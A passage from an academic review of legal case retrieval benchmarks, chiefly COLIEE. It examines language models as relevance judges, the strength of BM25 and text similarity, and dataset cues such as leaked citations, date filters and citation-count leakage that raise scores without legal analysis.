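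In the study by Shao and colleagues, 72 participants judged the relevance of cases, mostly taken from LeCaRD, and highlighted the passages they relied on. They were specialists in criminal law, lawyers from other fields, or people without legal training. Measured against expert labels, the two groups of lawyers were about equally accurate, but those from other fields disagreed with each other more. People without legal training made more mistakes, but often the same ones, so they agreed with each other more than some of the lawyers did. High agreement, or a high kappa, therefore does not show that the grades are correct.

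Legal training may matter less in other kinds of search. Wang's *Accuracy, Agreement, Speed, and Perceived Difficulty of Users’ Relevance Judgments for E-Discovery* compared how four law students and four library-science students judged documents for e-discovery, in which the parties to a lawsuit search emails and other records for evidence. On average, the two groups were equally accurate at judging the relevant documents. A sample of eight is tiny, but the result is plausible, since deciding whether an email concerns a certain contract requires less legal knowledge than deciding whether two crimes have the same elements.

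In Shao and colleagues' study, participants highlighted most in the first 30% of a judgment and then less and less until the last fifth, where the court gives its reasons and decision. The section with the highest share of highlighted sentences was the court's reasons, which CAIL2019-SCM leaves out.

The researchers also compared the highlights with the words that BM25, tf-idf and BERT weighted most heavily. For all three, these words were closer to the highlights of participants without legal training than to those of the lawyers. Such weights are only a rough guide to what a neural network uses. But when the researchers trained BERT to put more weight on the passages that lawyers had highlighted, it predicted relevance better from both the facts and the court's reasons.

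### Language models as judges

A language model could grade far more cases than lawyers can, including those outside the pool. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade LeCaRD candidates in steps modelled on the lawyers' work. The model extracted the material facts of each case, derived the legal facts from them, and compared the two cases on both kinds of facts. At each step it received similar examples with an expert's reasoning.

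The model's agreement with the lawyers' labels, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for legal facts and 0.62 for material facts. Without the guided extraction and comparison, the figures fell to 0.26 and 0.19. Unguided, the model sometimes labelled the theft of a car irrelevant to the theft of a wallet because the stolen objects were dissimilar. The experts had therefore supplied much of the legal judgement, and the high kappa mainly shows that the model could apply LeCaRD's criteria when given examples of how to do so.

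*NormasTCU* (Fernandes, de Castro and colleagues, 2026) tested the more recent practice of grading relevance with language models, using rules issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, which audits public spending. Four of the court's auditors independently graded 812 pairs of queries and documents on a scale from 0 to 2. Three language models, each with two kinds of prompt, graded the same pairs. Agreement between the models and the auditors (kappa) ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, and the models consistently graded too high.

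Even so, the models' grades often ranked 15 search systems in nearly the same order as the auditors' grades. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, often exceeded 0.90 for nDCG and another measure that rewards putting relevant results first. A tau of 0.90 means that the two rankings disagree on about five of the 105 pairs of systems. The rankings were less reliable for precision and recall, from which COLIEE computes its score. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a similar limit in earlier research, where model judges ranked systems well overall but less well on individual topics.

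Having an expert check the model's grades may not help much. Fernandes and colleagues describe another Brazilian dataset, JurisTCU, in which the expert agreed with all of the model's grades. Its developers warned that people tend to accept a grade they have already seen unless it is clearly wrong. The four auditors in NormasTCU graded independently, so their disagreements with the models are more informative.

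A greater risk is that the judge and the system it grades use the same model. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) measured this in general web-style search with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade relevance. Human judges confirmed that reranking existing systems' results with Umbrela improved them. But when Umbrela also graded the reranked results, twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95, compared with only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades. Umbrela's grades and the human grades differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate before reranking.

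Legal search is open to the same problem, since many systems now use language models as rerankers. If the same model both ranked and graded cases, its mistakes would be scored as correct. For example, a model that wrongly treats a car theft as irrelevant to a wallet theft would rank the case low and then grade it irrelevant. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) adds that a new method may lose points for finding relevant documents that the judge marks as irrelevant. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) notes that many researchers have warned of this circularity but few have measured it.

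Models can still produce training data if people grade the test cases. Ma and colleagues trained SAILER, a legal search model, on 20,000 pairs that GPT-3.5 had graded. Its nDCG on LeCaRD's human labels rose from 0.922 to 0.961.

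## How much of a high score comes from text similarity?

A system can often predict the labels by comparing texts, whether the labels come from judges' citations or lawyers' grades. In COLIEE, this comparison accounts for most of a good system's score. BM25 and dense retrieval can compare texts without identifying what the earlier case decided or why the judge needed it. But judges who face the same legal question tend to use the same words, so a score based on text similarity can still reflect legal relevance.

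### BM25's record in COLIEE

Rosa, Rodrigues and colleagues (2021) report in *Yes, BM25 is a Strong Baseline for Legal Case Retrieval* that their only run in the first year of the shared collection used plain BM25 and came second out of 15, with an F1 of 0.0937. The winning run scored 0.1917, the third 0.0456 and the median 0.0279. The winning team also used an older word-counting method, applied to the passages around the hidden citations. That team's BERT-based runs came third and fifth.

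Rosa and colleagues cut every judgment into overlapping passages of ten sentences. They compared each passage *b<sub>i</sub>* of the query case with each passage *c<sub>j</sub>* of a candidate, and scored the candidate by its best-matching pair:

$$s(b,c)=\max_{i,j}\ s(b_i,c_j)$$

A candidate case can rank highly because of one passage, which suits the task because the judge may have cited the case for one point. Using every passage of each query worked better in development, but scoring them all took more than a day on a four-core machine, so the submitted run used only the first 25.

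Second place did not require a high score that year, since the published precision and recall imply that the run found 118 of the 900 noticed cases and returned about 1,500 wrong ones. But word matching stayed competitive as other systems improved. In 2023 a team called IITDLI picked out the most informative terms in each query, searched with BM25, filtered the results by year and set a cutoff. *Summary of the Competition on Legal Information,Extraction/Entailment (COLIEE) 2023* (Goebel, Kano and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team's best run came third with 0.2874. The winner scored 0.3001 with a much more elaborate system, which included a neural network trained on 500,000 American judgments. The 2025 runner-up, described in *UQLegalAI@COLIEE2025* (2025), used BM25 to cut each query's candidates to ten, then ranked those with a neural network that uses links between cases and chose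 five.

BM25 can also look much weaker than it is. On the 2026 training data, Alshehri and colleagues report an F1 of 0.165 for BM25 alone, whereas *ABAI at COLIEE 2026 Task 1* (Cho, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.033. The first figure is for five returned cases per query, while the precision and recall behind the second imply about 50. Cho and colleagues applied a single score threshold to all queries. BM25 scores rise with query length, so this threshold probably let through far too many cases for the longest judgments.

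### Why long judgments favoured word matching

*THUIR@COLIEE 2023* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023), by that year's winning team, compares single methods on 187 training queries set aside for testing. Each method returned five cases per query. The neural networks could read at most 512 tokens, so the team also tested the word-matching methods with that limit.

| Method | F1 with at most 512 tokens | F1 with the whole text |
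|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.1012 | 0.1541 |
| QLD, another word-matching method | 0.1035 | 0.1484 |
| LEGAL-BERT, trained on legal text | 0.0888 | – |
| RoBERTa, trained on general text | 0.1046 | – |
| SAILER, built for legal search | 0.1385 | – |

BM25 came first only because it could use the whole text. When limited to the same amount of text as the other models, it was no better than RoBERTa and clearly worse than SAILER. Of the 935 cases that full-text BM25 returned, 137 were correct, compared with 123 for SAILER and 90 for the limited version of BM25.

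The contrast is larger in *REAKASE-8B* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025). On the 2022 and 2023 test sets, BM25 had F1 scores of 19.4% and 21.4%, while LEGAL-BERT had only 4.85% and 6.03%. The judgments in these sets average 6,785 and 5,566 tokens, so LEGAL-BERT, with its 512-token limit, reads less than a tenth of a typical one. It had learned legal vocabulary but had not been trained to place related cases close together. Its low score is therefore poor evidence that understanding legal language doesn't help. In the same comparison, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a newer general-purpose model not adapted to law, beat BM25 on both sets, with 23.5% and 23.9%.

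Cho and colleagues saw a similar effect of length within one model. Their dense retrieval placed 43.5% of the noticed cases among its first 200 results with a 512-token limit and 61.1% with a 4,096-token limit. The latter was slightly more than the 57.8% from their combined BM25 searches.

Adjusting BM25's two constants raised its recall at 200 from 57.0% to 63.0%, without any training. The best setting was *k*<sub>1</sub> = 4.5 and *b* = 1, and Li, Su and colleagues had also needed high values (3 and 1). A high *k*<sub>1</sub> gives repetition more weight. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count about twice as much as one at the usual setting of 1.2, and 3.8 times as much at 4.5. This makes sense because a judgment that mentions "state protection" repeatedly is probably about that topic. Cho and colleagues attribute most of the gain to *b*, saying the new setting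 penalises long documents less. But in the BM25 formula, *b* = 1 penalises long documents more than any lower value does.

Length is only part of the explanation for BM25's success. In *Towards an In-Depth Comprehension of Case Relevance for Better Legal Retrieval*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), whose system won that year, add that law has many specialised terms and that matching them is often enough to recognise a relevant case. Six of the 14 features in their system are word-matching scores or ranks. The tests by Woo and colleagues also support the view that length is not the whole explanation. Their queries were short passages from briefs, and BM25 and ColBERT still did better than SAILER and CaseEncoder, two models built for legal cases, though neither of those two had been trained on the briefs.

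### How the 2026 winner works

The winning system in 2026, by Ngo and colleagues, does its first search without BM25. It has four stages:

1. It removes French text, candidates dated later than the query, and candidates that are themselves queries.
2. Two general-purpose embedding models, Octen-Embedding-8B and E5-Mistral-7B-Instruct, convert the judgments into vectors, one chunk at a time. The team did not train either model on COLIEE data. The candidates closest to the query go on to the next stage.
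3. A reranker reorders these candidates.
4. Another model predicts how many cases the judge cited, and the system cuts the list at that number.

In the second stage, the system computes the score of a candidate *d* for a query *q* as

$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j\ q_i\cdot d_j$$

where *q<sub>i</sub>* and *d<sub>j</sub>* are the vectors of their chunks. Each chunk of the query is matched with the closest chunk of the candidate, and the system adds up the results.

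Adding up the match scores for each chunk of a query favours cases that resemble the query as a whole, although judges often cite a case for a single rule. Suppose the query is a refugee judgment with three chunks, on credibility, state protection and poor interpreting. Candidate X, a leading case on state protection, matches them at 0.3, 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 1.5. Candidate Y, an ordinary refugee case, matches each at 0.6, for a total of 1.8. Y ranks first, even if the judge cited X. Rosa and colleagues counted only the best-matching pair, which would rank X first, with 0.9 against 0.6.

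This second stage already does surprisingly well. Ngo and colleagues report that E5-Mistral placed 33.1% of the noticed cases in its first five results, or 579 of the 1,750. If the team had simply submitted those five cases for each of the 400 queries, the score would have been

$$F_1=\frac{2\times579}{2000+1750}=0.309$$

That score is 73% of the winning score of 0.4220 and just below the run by Alshehri and colleagues that came 11th out of 54. The first-stage filters presumably contributed to the recall figures. Even so, a general-purpose text-comparison model with no training on how Canadian judges cite would have beaten most of the submissions.

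The team tried two kinds of reranker in the third stage. For the first, it fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-Reranker-4B and 8B, on COLIEE's training data. Each model's score for a candidate is the probability of "yes" rather than "no" as the answer to whether the candidate is relevant to the query. The system then adds the two scores to the second-stage score, giving the larger model's score the most weight.

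The other reranker is a small neural network that receives only a list of numbers about each pair of cases. These include BM25 scores, the closest match between vectors, the candidate's ranks in the earlier searches, the area of law, the type of case, and similarity measures for "propositions", short statements that a language model extracts from the judgments. The idea of using propositions came from UMNLP, the runner-up in 2024, which compared cases at the level of paragraphs, sentences and propositions (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025*). Most of the network's inputs therefore measure text similarity at several scales.

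The small network scored 0.4220 and the fine-tuned language models scored 0.3880. The network found 37 more noticed cases while returning about 115 fewer cases in total. Combining the two gave 0.4200, so adding the language models did not improve the network's score.

Ngo and colleagues credit the result to features such as "cited article overlap" and "charge alignment". However, their description of the system lists neither, and charges would be an odd feature for a court that hears mostly immigration and administrative cases. The feature-based version worked better in this system, but they publish no test of the network with features removed, so the comparison doesn't show which features were responsible. One possible reason for the gap is that the network received BM25 scores and the language models did not. The language models may also have needed more training, since the team changed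 only a small set of added weights, at a low learning rate.

### What each group of features adds

Alshehri and colleagues used development queries to run an ablation, a test in which researchers add or remove parts of a system and measure how the score changes. Their system gives 34 features to LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees. They started with BM25 scores and added the other groups of features one at a time.

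| Features | F1 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 only | 16.50 | – |
| + retrieval features | 27.56 | 11.06 |
| + structural features | 29.37 | 1.81 |
| + authority features | 30.49 | 1.12 |
| + temporal features | 31.18 | 0.69 |
| + all available training data | 35.70 | 4.52 |

The retrieval features include vector closeness and several other measures of shared words. For the structural features, the system divides each judgment into background, issues, analysis and decision, then measures what share of their words two paragraphs have in common, within and across those sections. Both groups measure text similarity, although the structural features sound more legal. Together with BM25, they account for 29.37 of the 31.18 points reached by the full set of features. The authority features reflect how often other judgments cite a candidate, and the temporal features compare dates.

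The two most useful features both combine the BM25 ranking with the dense one, using reciprocal rank fusion:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_i \frac{1}{k+r_i(d)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>*(*d*) is the rank of candidate *d* in list *i*. With *k* = 10, a case that is third in both lists gets 1/13 + 1/13 = 0.154. A case that is first in one list and twentieth in the other gets 1/11 + 1/30 = 0.124. The formula rewards candidates that resemble the query in both vocabulary and general meaning. The two features together supplied about a fifth of the improvement that LightGBM attributed to all 34.

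An ablation shows how much a component contributes given the rest of the system, so the order in which researchers add components can change the result. Suppose two features contain nearly the same information, and either one alone would raise F1 from 16 to 25, but both together would raise it only to 27. The feature added first gets credit for nine points and the other for two. The authority and temporal features were added last in this ablation, so the table may understate how useful they would be on their own.

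Two of the date features each had almost no importance by itself, but removing both lowered F1 by 2.08 points. Adding the entire temporal group, which includes them, had raised it by only 0.69 points. The other features may depend on these two, since a decision tree can use a date to split the candidates and then apply different tests to each part. The two experiments may also have started from different versions of the model.

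Cho and colleagues removed components from a complete system instead of adding them, and got a different ranking of the components' importance. The full system had an F1 of 0.311 in cross-validation on the training data. Without its cross-encoder, a reranker that reads the query and candidate together, F1 fell to 0.236. Removing only a group of five word-based features lowered the full system's F1 to 0.289, and removing any other group lowered it by no more than 0.012. The difference between these drops probably exaggerates the advantage of reading the two texts together over counting words, because the BM25 scores stayed in the system throughout. BM25 also chose the candidates, and a word-matching formula picked many of the passages that the cross-encoder read.

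Alshehri and colleagues found that neither a fine-tuned cross-encoder nor a large language model improved on LightGBM in their system. They attribute this to truncation, which cut off the analysis and decision sections. So a neural reranker's value depends a good deal on which text it receives.

An ablation measures how much a feature helps, but it can't determine why. For example, shared words in the analysis sections could raise the score because the judges discussed the same legal question or because they used the same stock paragraph on the standard of review, and both would produce the same gain.

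### Does generated reasoning help?

Tang and colleagues tried to get closer to the legal content. For each judgment, their ReaKase-8B system creates a short text from several parts:

- a summary of the facts in about 50 words, written by GPT-5;
- the "issues", which are simply all the sentences in the analysis that contain a hidden citation;
- relations between people and events, such as "claimant, filed, an appeal";
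- an explanation in about 100 words, also by GPT-5, of how the judgment follows from the facts and issues.

ReaKase-8B is a version of Qwen3-Embedding-8B fine-tuned to place the text for a query close to the texts for its noticed cases. Its F1 was 27.0% on the 2022 test and 28.7% on the 2023 test, compared with 23.5% and 23.9% for the original model.

Most of that gain did not come from the reasoning.

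| Version | F1, 2022 (%) | F1, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, not fine-tuned | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuned, without relations or reasoning | 26.7 | 27.0 |
| With relations only | 24.2 | 28.2 |
| With reasoning only | 26.6 | 28.6 |
| With both | 27.0 | 28.7 |

Fine-tuning on the facts and issues added about three points on each test. Adding both the relations and the reasoning contributed another 0.3 points in 2022 and 1.7 in 2023. That is a few more correct answers among the 1,263 noticed cases of 2022, and about 22 more among the 859 of 2023. Tang and colleagues describe the drop without the two components as substantial, which does not fit the 2022 result well. The order of the results improved more, with nDCG for the first five cases rising by 1.8 points in 2022 and 3.9 in 2023, but COLIEE's score ignores order.

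The 28.7% also matches what IITDLI achieved on the same 2023 test with BM25, a year filter and a cutoff. The comparison is uneven because ReaKase-8B always returned five cases per query and Tang and colleagues mention no year filter. It still suggests that the reasoning helps little in practice compared with choosing which candidates to exclude and how many to return.

One example in the paper looks more like legal analysis. In the query case, a man who had made payments to a Somali organisation argued that he should not be barred from Canada as a member because he had acted under duress. With the generated reasoning, the system found a noticed case that a lawyer would also choose, about a man who had served in Iranian intelligence and also claimed duress. Without it, the system returned a case under the same section of the immigration statute that was about the meaning of membership and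 procedural fairness.

However, the word "duress" appears in the generated explanations of the query and the correct case, but not in that of the wrong case. GPT-5 reduced thousands of words to about a hundred and kept the term that mattered, so the embedding model may have needed only to match similar words. Running BM25 on the generated explanations would test this, but Tang and colleagues do not report doing so. If BM25 did almost as well, GPT-5 would be doing the legal work when it wrote the explanations, and the retrieval step would still be text matching.

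GPT-5 may also have recognised some of the judgments. Its explanation of the query names *Ryan*, a precedent on duress, although COLIEE hides citations. The name may have remained elsewhere in the judgment, or GPT-5 may have supplied it from memory, which would partly defeat the purpose of hiding citations.

### Missed cases and confident mistakes

Cho and colleagues examined their system's failures on the newest 401 training queries because the organisers had not released the answers to the official test. These queries had 1,643 noticed cases, of which the system found 369. Of the 1,274 it missed, half (637) never reached the pool of 200 candidates, and the other half reached it but ranked too low for the system to return them.

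These counts give an F1 of 0.266 under COLIEE's formula. Cho and colleagues report 0.345 for the model, which matches the counts only if one excludes the 637 noticed cases that never entered the pool.

The winning system's losses were split differently between the stages. E5-Mistral placed 1,481 of the 1,750 noticed cases in its first 200 results, and the final run returned 736 correct cases. If the later stages chose only from those 200, the first search missed about 270 noticed cases and the later stages dropped about 745. Part of the difference comes from the collections, because 200 candidates are more than a tenth of the test files for 2026 but only about 2% of the 9,556 documents that Cho and colleagues searched. In both systems, though, hundreds of noticed cases were similar enough to the query to pass the first search but were then rejected in favor of other candidates.

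Some of these losses had a technical cause. To save computation, the cross-encoder processed only about 50 of the 200 candidates for each query. In a sample of 100 queries, it skipped 105 of the 305 noticed cases in the pool, which gave them a cross-encoder score of zero. It processed other noticed cases but still rejected them. In one administrative-law query, a noticed case ranked fourth in the pool and shared a statute with the query, but the cross-encoder scored it 0.045 out of 1, and the system dropped it.

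The system returned 762 wrong cases, 598 of them with a confidence above 0.9. Cho and colleagues conclude that it was "confident and wrong" about candidates that look like precedents. The confidence figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the system returned only cases that scored at least 0.88, so almost any mistake would count as confident. But the scores were certainly too high to read as probabilities. Even if all 369 correct cases also scored above 0.9, only about 38% of the cases above 0.9 would have been right.

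Of the 762 accepted cases counted as wrong, 651 were among the first five candidates in the pool, which BM25 had ordered. These were usually cases whose wording closely resembled the query's. Nobody checked whether some of them were useful cases that the judge had not cited, so the number of real errors is unknown.

The system's success also varied by area of law. It found 20% of the noticed cases in immigration and 21% in administrative law, but 41% in tax. The tax figure is uncertain because it comes from only 61 noticed cases, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Immigration judgments share a lot of vocabulary and many stock paragraphs, so similar wording is probably less useful there for identifying the cited case.

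### Shared wording and shared legal issues

These systems rely mostly on text similarity, but that alone doesn't make their scores legally meaningless. Two judgments can share words because they deal with the same legal question, because they come from the same kind of dispute, or because the later judge borrowed wording from the earlier case.

Suppose a refugee judgment says, "The claimant must rebut the presumption of state protection with clear and convincing evidence," and cites a precedent with nearly the same sentence. BM25 will score the precedent highly because "rebut", "presumption" and "convincing" are fairly rare words. The result is legally sound, since those words state the rule that the judge applied. But many other refugee judgments contain the same sentence, so the wording identifies the issue but not which case the judge cited for it. This would produce the kind of mistakes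 that Cho and colleagues found.

Borrowed wording also gives systems an advantage that a lawyer would not have. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* warns that a citing paragraph often quotes or paraphrases the cited one, whereas lawyers rarely search with quotations. Benchmarks with citation labels therefore favour methods that match words. The winners of 2021 and 2023 exploited this. Li, Su and colleagues reduced each query to the sentences that contained a hidden citation, the ones most likely to restate the precedent.

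Neural search also benefits from shared wording. In the same tests on judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, when BM25 and an OpenAI embedding model both found the cited paragraph, it shared an average of 56 three-word sequences with the query. When only BM25 found it, the average was 42. The embedding model did worse as the texts diverged, although it should have been better at recognising a rule in different words. One query covered both the ban on inhuman treatment and the rules on European arrest warrants. The court had cited a paragraph on arrest warrants, but four of the model's first five results were about inhuman treatment. The Court of Justice repeats itself more than most courts, so the effect is probably weaker in Canada.

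To separate the two explanations, researchers would need candidates that share equally many words with the query but answer different legal questions, like the two cases in the duress example. Lawyers would have to choose these pairs, because selecting them by citation would bring back the problem of useful cases that went uncited. Researchers could also hide the judge's analysis from the system, as COLIEE did in 2018. If scores then fell sharply, it would mean that much of the current performance depends on that analysis.

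## Which cues in the data raise scores without any legal analysis?

Apart from shared wording, COLIEE scores benefit from cues that have less to do with the dispute. Some come from the way the organisers assembled the files, and others, such as dates, are facts that a system can use without analysing the case. The winning systems of 2023, 2024 and 2026 all used rules that involve neither legal content nor reasoning. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the further training of large language models that includes COLIEE among its tests, nevertheless argues that a model "must rely on legal content and reasoning" because the organisers redact the references.

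### Citations that survived the redaction

Cho and colleagues show a 2026 training case in which the name of a cited case was removed, but "344 N.R. 257; 2005 FCA 404" remains next to the redaction tag. The second part is a neutral citation, which identifies the judgment as number 404 of the Federal Court of Appeal in 2005, so anyone with a Canadian legal database could look it up.

A system that has only the COLIEE files can use the number only if the cited judgment's own file also contains it. Only 33 of the 1,848 test files contain what looks like their own identifier. Full citations also rarely survive. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* counts 113 in the 2026 test files, against 35,434 suppressed fragments, and 375 against 214,824 in the training files. Even if all 33 test files were noticed cases and a surviving citation led to each, direct matching would find only about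 2% of the 1,750 correct answers. The count of surviving citations may miss partial remnants like the one Cho and colleagues found, but the lack of identifiers limits their use too.

A leftover number can also cause wrong matches. If two judgments both cite 2005 FCA 404 and the number remains in both texts, BM25 will score the pair highly because the number is rare. But neither judgment necessarily cites the other, so BM25 would often retrieve a coupled case, which COLIEE counts as an error.

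Even when the redaction works, the number of tags is informative, because a judgment with forty tags probably has more noticed cases than one with four. Li, Su and colleagues gave their ranking model the tag counts for the query and the candidate, and Li, Chen and colleagues did the same a year later. Neither team measured what these two features contributed. A lawyer with a new dispute has no tags to count, because the judge has not yet cited anything.

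Other datasets have similar leaks. Rampisela and colleagues warn that earlier datasets with paragraph-level citations leave clues in the query text, which may inflate scores. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* found only one test query in CLERC, out of 2,851, whose whole text appears word for word in the correct answer.

### Query cases are rarely correct answers

Ngo and colleagues, the 2026 winners, removed every candidate that was also a query, because judges in the dataset rarely cite those cases. The 1,848 test files probably include the 400 queries, in which case this rule removes 21.6% of the collection before the system compares any texts.

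The pattern comes from how the organisers built the collection. Apart from the queries, most files are there because at least one query cites them. Li, Su and colleagues found that the 959 training queries of 2023 were noticed an average of 0.056 times each, or about 54 times in total. The other 3,441 files must account for the remaining correct answers, about 4,425 in all or 1.3 per file. A file that was not a query was therefore about 23 times as likely to be a correct answer for some query. Excluding the queries removed more than a fifth of the candidates but only 1.2% of the correct answers. By 2025, when the organisers drew query cases and noticed cases from separate sets, excluding the queries removed no correct answers.

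No lawyer could use the rule of rejecting any judgment that is itself a query, since real judgments are not labelled as queries. A judgment that cites earlier cases can itself become a precedent a year later. Suppose a 2015 refugee judgment and a 2013 judgment about a claimant from the same country are both queries. The 2013 judgment could be exactly what a lawyer needs for the 2015 case, but the system rejects it because the organisers also used it as a test question.

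The rule's measured benefit is small. In 2023 it raised F1 from 0.2175 to 0.2197 on the queries that Li, Su and colleagues set aside for testing. Removing a wrong candidate helps only if the case that replaces it is correct, and usually it isn't. Ngo and colleagues report no score without the rule.

### One query for each noticed case

Li, Chen and colleagues, who won in 2024, reported that different queries in the 2021 to 2023 data did not share noticed cases. Their system therefore limited how many queries could receive the same candidate, and a limit of one worked best on their development data. If this left a query with no answers, the system restored its two highest-scoring candidates.

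If each case is the correct answer to only one query, the data is the opposite of how precedent works, since a leading case matters because many later judgments rely on it. The 2022 test set fits this pattern, with 1,263 correct answers and 1,263 files that were not queries. But the 2023 training set had more correct answers than files, so some noticed cases must have repeated. Some also repeated in the 2026 test set. If no query there was also a noticed case, at most 1,448 files supplied the 1,750 correct answers, so at least 302 answers were repeats.

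The winning run of 2024 ranked candidates with QLD, a word-matching formula, and then applied simple rules: the limit on repeats, the exclusion of queries, a date filter and a cutoff. It scored 0.4432, slightly above the same team's run that combined 14 features, including scores from two neural networks, which scored 0.4342. Li, Chen and colleagues do not report QLD's score without the rules, so it is unclear how much the limit on repeats contributed. The choice of formula also mattered, because another word-matching method with the same kinds of rules scored only 0.3548.

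### Dates

Many teams filter out judgments dated after the query case, which the judge could not have cited. This filter is legally sound and only recreates the conditions a lawyer works under, since a database searched in 2012 has no judgments from 2014.

Li, Su and colleagues measured the effect of dates most clearly. Filtering by date raised their F1 from 0.1944 to 0.2175, more than excluding queries and applying the cutoff combined. Alshehri and colleagues gained 2.7 points, but they removed later judgments and self-matches together. A self-match, in which the system returns the query's own file, took up one of the system's five places for each query. In the 2026 winner's first search, about 10% of the cases ranked sixth to tenth were correct. A rough calculation suggests that replacing a self-match with such a case for every query would add about 2.2 points, so dates may explain only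 a small part of the gain.

The date filter lowered Cho and colleagues' F1 from 0.3453 to 0.3304, and a more selective version made almost no difference. Their program found a year for 99.5% of the files, but it was not always the year of the decision. Of the 4,767 noticed cases in their candidate pools, 607 had an extracted year later than the query's. The filter removed all 607, which lowered recall by 7.4 points.

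Such errors can arise because the files have no reliable date field. Li, Su and colleagues therefore took the largest plausible year in the text as the year of the decision, and *UQLegalAI@COLIEE2025* describes a similar rule based on the latest date. Suppose a 2008 judgment mentions a work permit valid until 2013, and a judge cites that judgment in 2011. The rule dates the precedent to 2013 and rejects it as later than the citing case. Li, Chen and colleagues say that using the latest date minimises wrong exclusions. This is true for the query, where a later date lets in more candidates, but a later date for a candidate makes its wrong exclusion more likely.

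Alshehri and colleagues also gave their system a feature for whether a candidate case was one to 15 years older than the query case, because 82% of the citations fell in that range. Lawyers tend to prefer recent authority too, but they would not discard a leading case for being 20 years old.

Dates can also distort a score, less obviously, when a system uses passages about a candidate from judgments written after the query. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* tested this on European human rights judgments. Its method adds to each candidate the passages in which other judgments cite it, since these often state what the case stands for. On the development queries, BM25 found 69.4% of the correct cases in its first 1,000 results. This rose to 87.4% with all the citing passages, but only to 84.8% with those written before the query. About 15% of the apparent gain therefore came from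 passages written after the query.

### Popularity

Judges are likely to cite cases that many others have already cited, so favoring frequently cited cases can raise a system's score whatever the query is about. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* ranked the European cases only by how often earlier judgments had cited them. The first 1,000 contained 39.2% of the correct answers, compared with less than 10% for a random selection. BM25 found 62.3%, and BM25 combined with the citation count found 70.9%.

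However, the combination lowered mean average precision, which rewards placing correct cases early, from 10.1% to 9.0%. Popularity was much less useful on the American dataset CLERC. The count alone found 9.4% of the correct cases, compared with 55.3% for BM25, and no weighting of the count that the researchers tried improved on BM25 in development.

A case's citation count is less informative in COLIEE than in a real citation database. Teams know only which cases the training queries cite, so the counts depend on which judgments the organisers chose as queries. A landmark decision could have a count of one. Alshehri and colleagues gained 1.12 points in development from features based on such counts, but they computed the counts from the training collection. The test uses a separate collection, so the counts can help there only for judgments that appear in both.

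Cho and colleagues found that these counts can also leak the answers. If only one training query cites case X, then X's count of one comes from the same citation the model is supposed to predict when it trains on that query. Because the counts include each query's own citations, every correct answer in training has a count above zero, and the model learns that a candidate with a count of zero must be wrong.

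The rule fails on new queries because their citations are not in the counts. Only 37% of the correct answers for the held-out queries had a count above zero. The model had learned to reject the other 63%, and F1 fell by 0.18. Cho and colleagues corrected this by excluding each query's own citations from the counts used for that query. X then has a count of zero when the model trains on the query that cites it, as it would if the query were new. With this change, the same features raised F1 by 0.014.

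The gain was positive in all eight training runs, which differed only in their random settings, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain it. But every run used the same queries, and the result might not hold for other queries.

Cho and colleagues detected the leak by comparing the share of correct answers with a count above zero in the training queries and in the held-out queries. If the counts had also included the held-out queries' own citations, the two shares would have matched, and the leak would probably have looked like a large improvement. Alshehri and colleagues describe no correction of this kind, so part of their development gain could come from a similar leak.

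### Judges and the number of answers

Cho and colleagues also extracted judges' names from the files. Among the 200 candidates for each query, correct ones shared an average of 0.22 names with the query, compared with 0.13 for incorrect ones. In one example, a 2012 judgment about a Mexican family's refugee claim cites a 2010 refugee decision by the same judge. The text search ranked the earlier decision only 63rd, but the two files share two judges' names and three references to statutes.

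This pattern may arise because judges cite their own earlier decisions or because some hear many disputes of the same kind. A name may also point to the author of a missing case, as when a judgment says "as Justice Roy explained in" before a hidden citation. The cue adds little to the score, since removing all nine features in its group, which also covered statutes, areas of law and outcomes, lowered F1 by only 0.006.

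Guessing how many cases the judge cited can affect scores more. In the 2023 system of Li, Su and colleagues, a cutoff that returned four to six cases, depending on their scores, raised F1 from 0.2197 to 0.2276. Cho and colleagues tested six ways of setting the number for each query, including a model trained to predict it. All six scored 0.018 to 0.083 lower than a single score threshold for all queries. When they used the correct answers to choose the best number for each query, F1 rose by 0.039. That is roughly the most their system could gain from guessing the number perfectly without improving its ranking.

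Assuming the wrong number of noticed cases per query can make a system's score understate its ability. *Thomson* describes the task as finding "the one or two cases" that the query probably cites. If its 499 queries have about as many noticed cases each as the 2026 queries, a model that always returned two correct cases would have an F1 of only about 0.63.

### What a lawyer could use

The cues differ in whether a lawyer would have them and whether they have any legal meaning.

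| Cue | Would a lawyer have it? | Does it have legal meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate is later than the query | Yes, but a real search would not include such cases | Yes, because a later case cannot be a precedent |
| Age of an earlier case | Yes | Some, because older decisions may be out of date |
| How often judges cite a case | Yes, from a legal database | Some, because it suggests authority, though not on the issue in dispute |
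| The same judge | Yes, once the court has assigned one | A little, because judges may follow their own reasoning |
| Remnants of hidden citations, and tags | No | No |
| A candidate is also a query | No | No |
| Each noticed case belongs to one query | No | No, and it is false of real precedents |
| How many cases the judge cited | No, because the judgment does not exist yet | Very little |

Even the cues with legal meaning only narrow a search. A lawyer who knows that a case is recent, frequently cited and decided by the right judge still has to read it to find out whether it helps the client.

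### Removing the cues

Organisers can remove some cues when they build a dataset. In ECtHR-PCR, the candidates for each query are limited to cases decided before it, which excludes later judgments and the query itself. The queries contain only the facts, and the test cases are more recent than the training cases. COLIEE's organisers could similarly publish decision dates, remove the queries from the collection and add judgments that no query cites.

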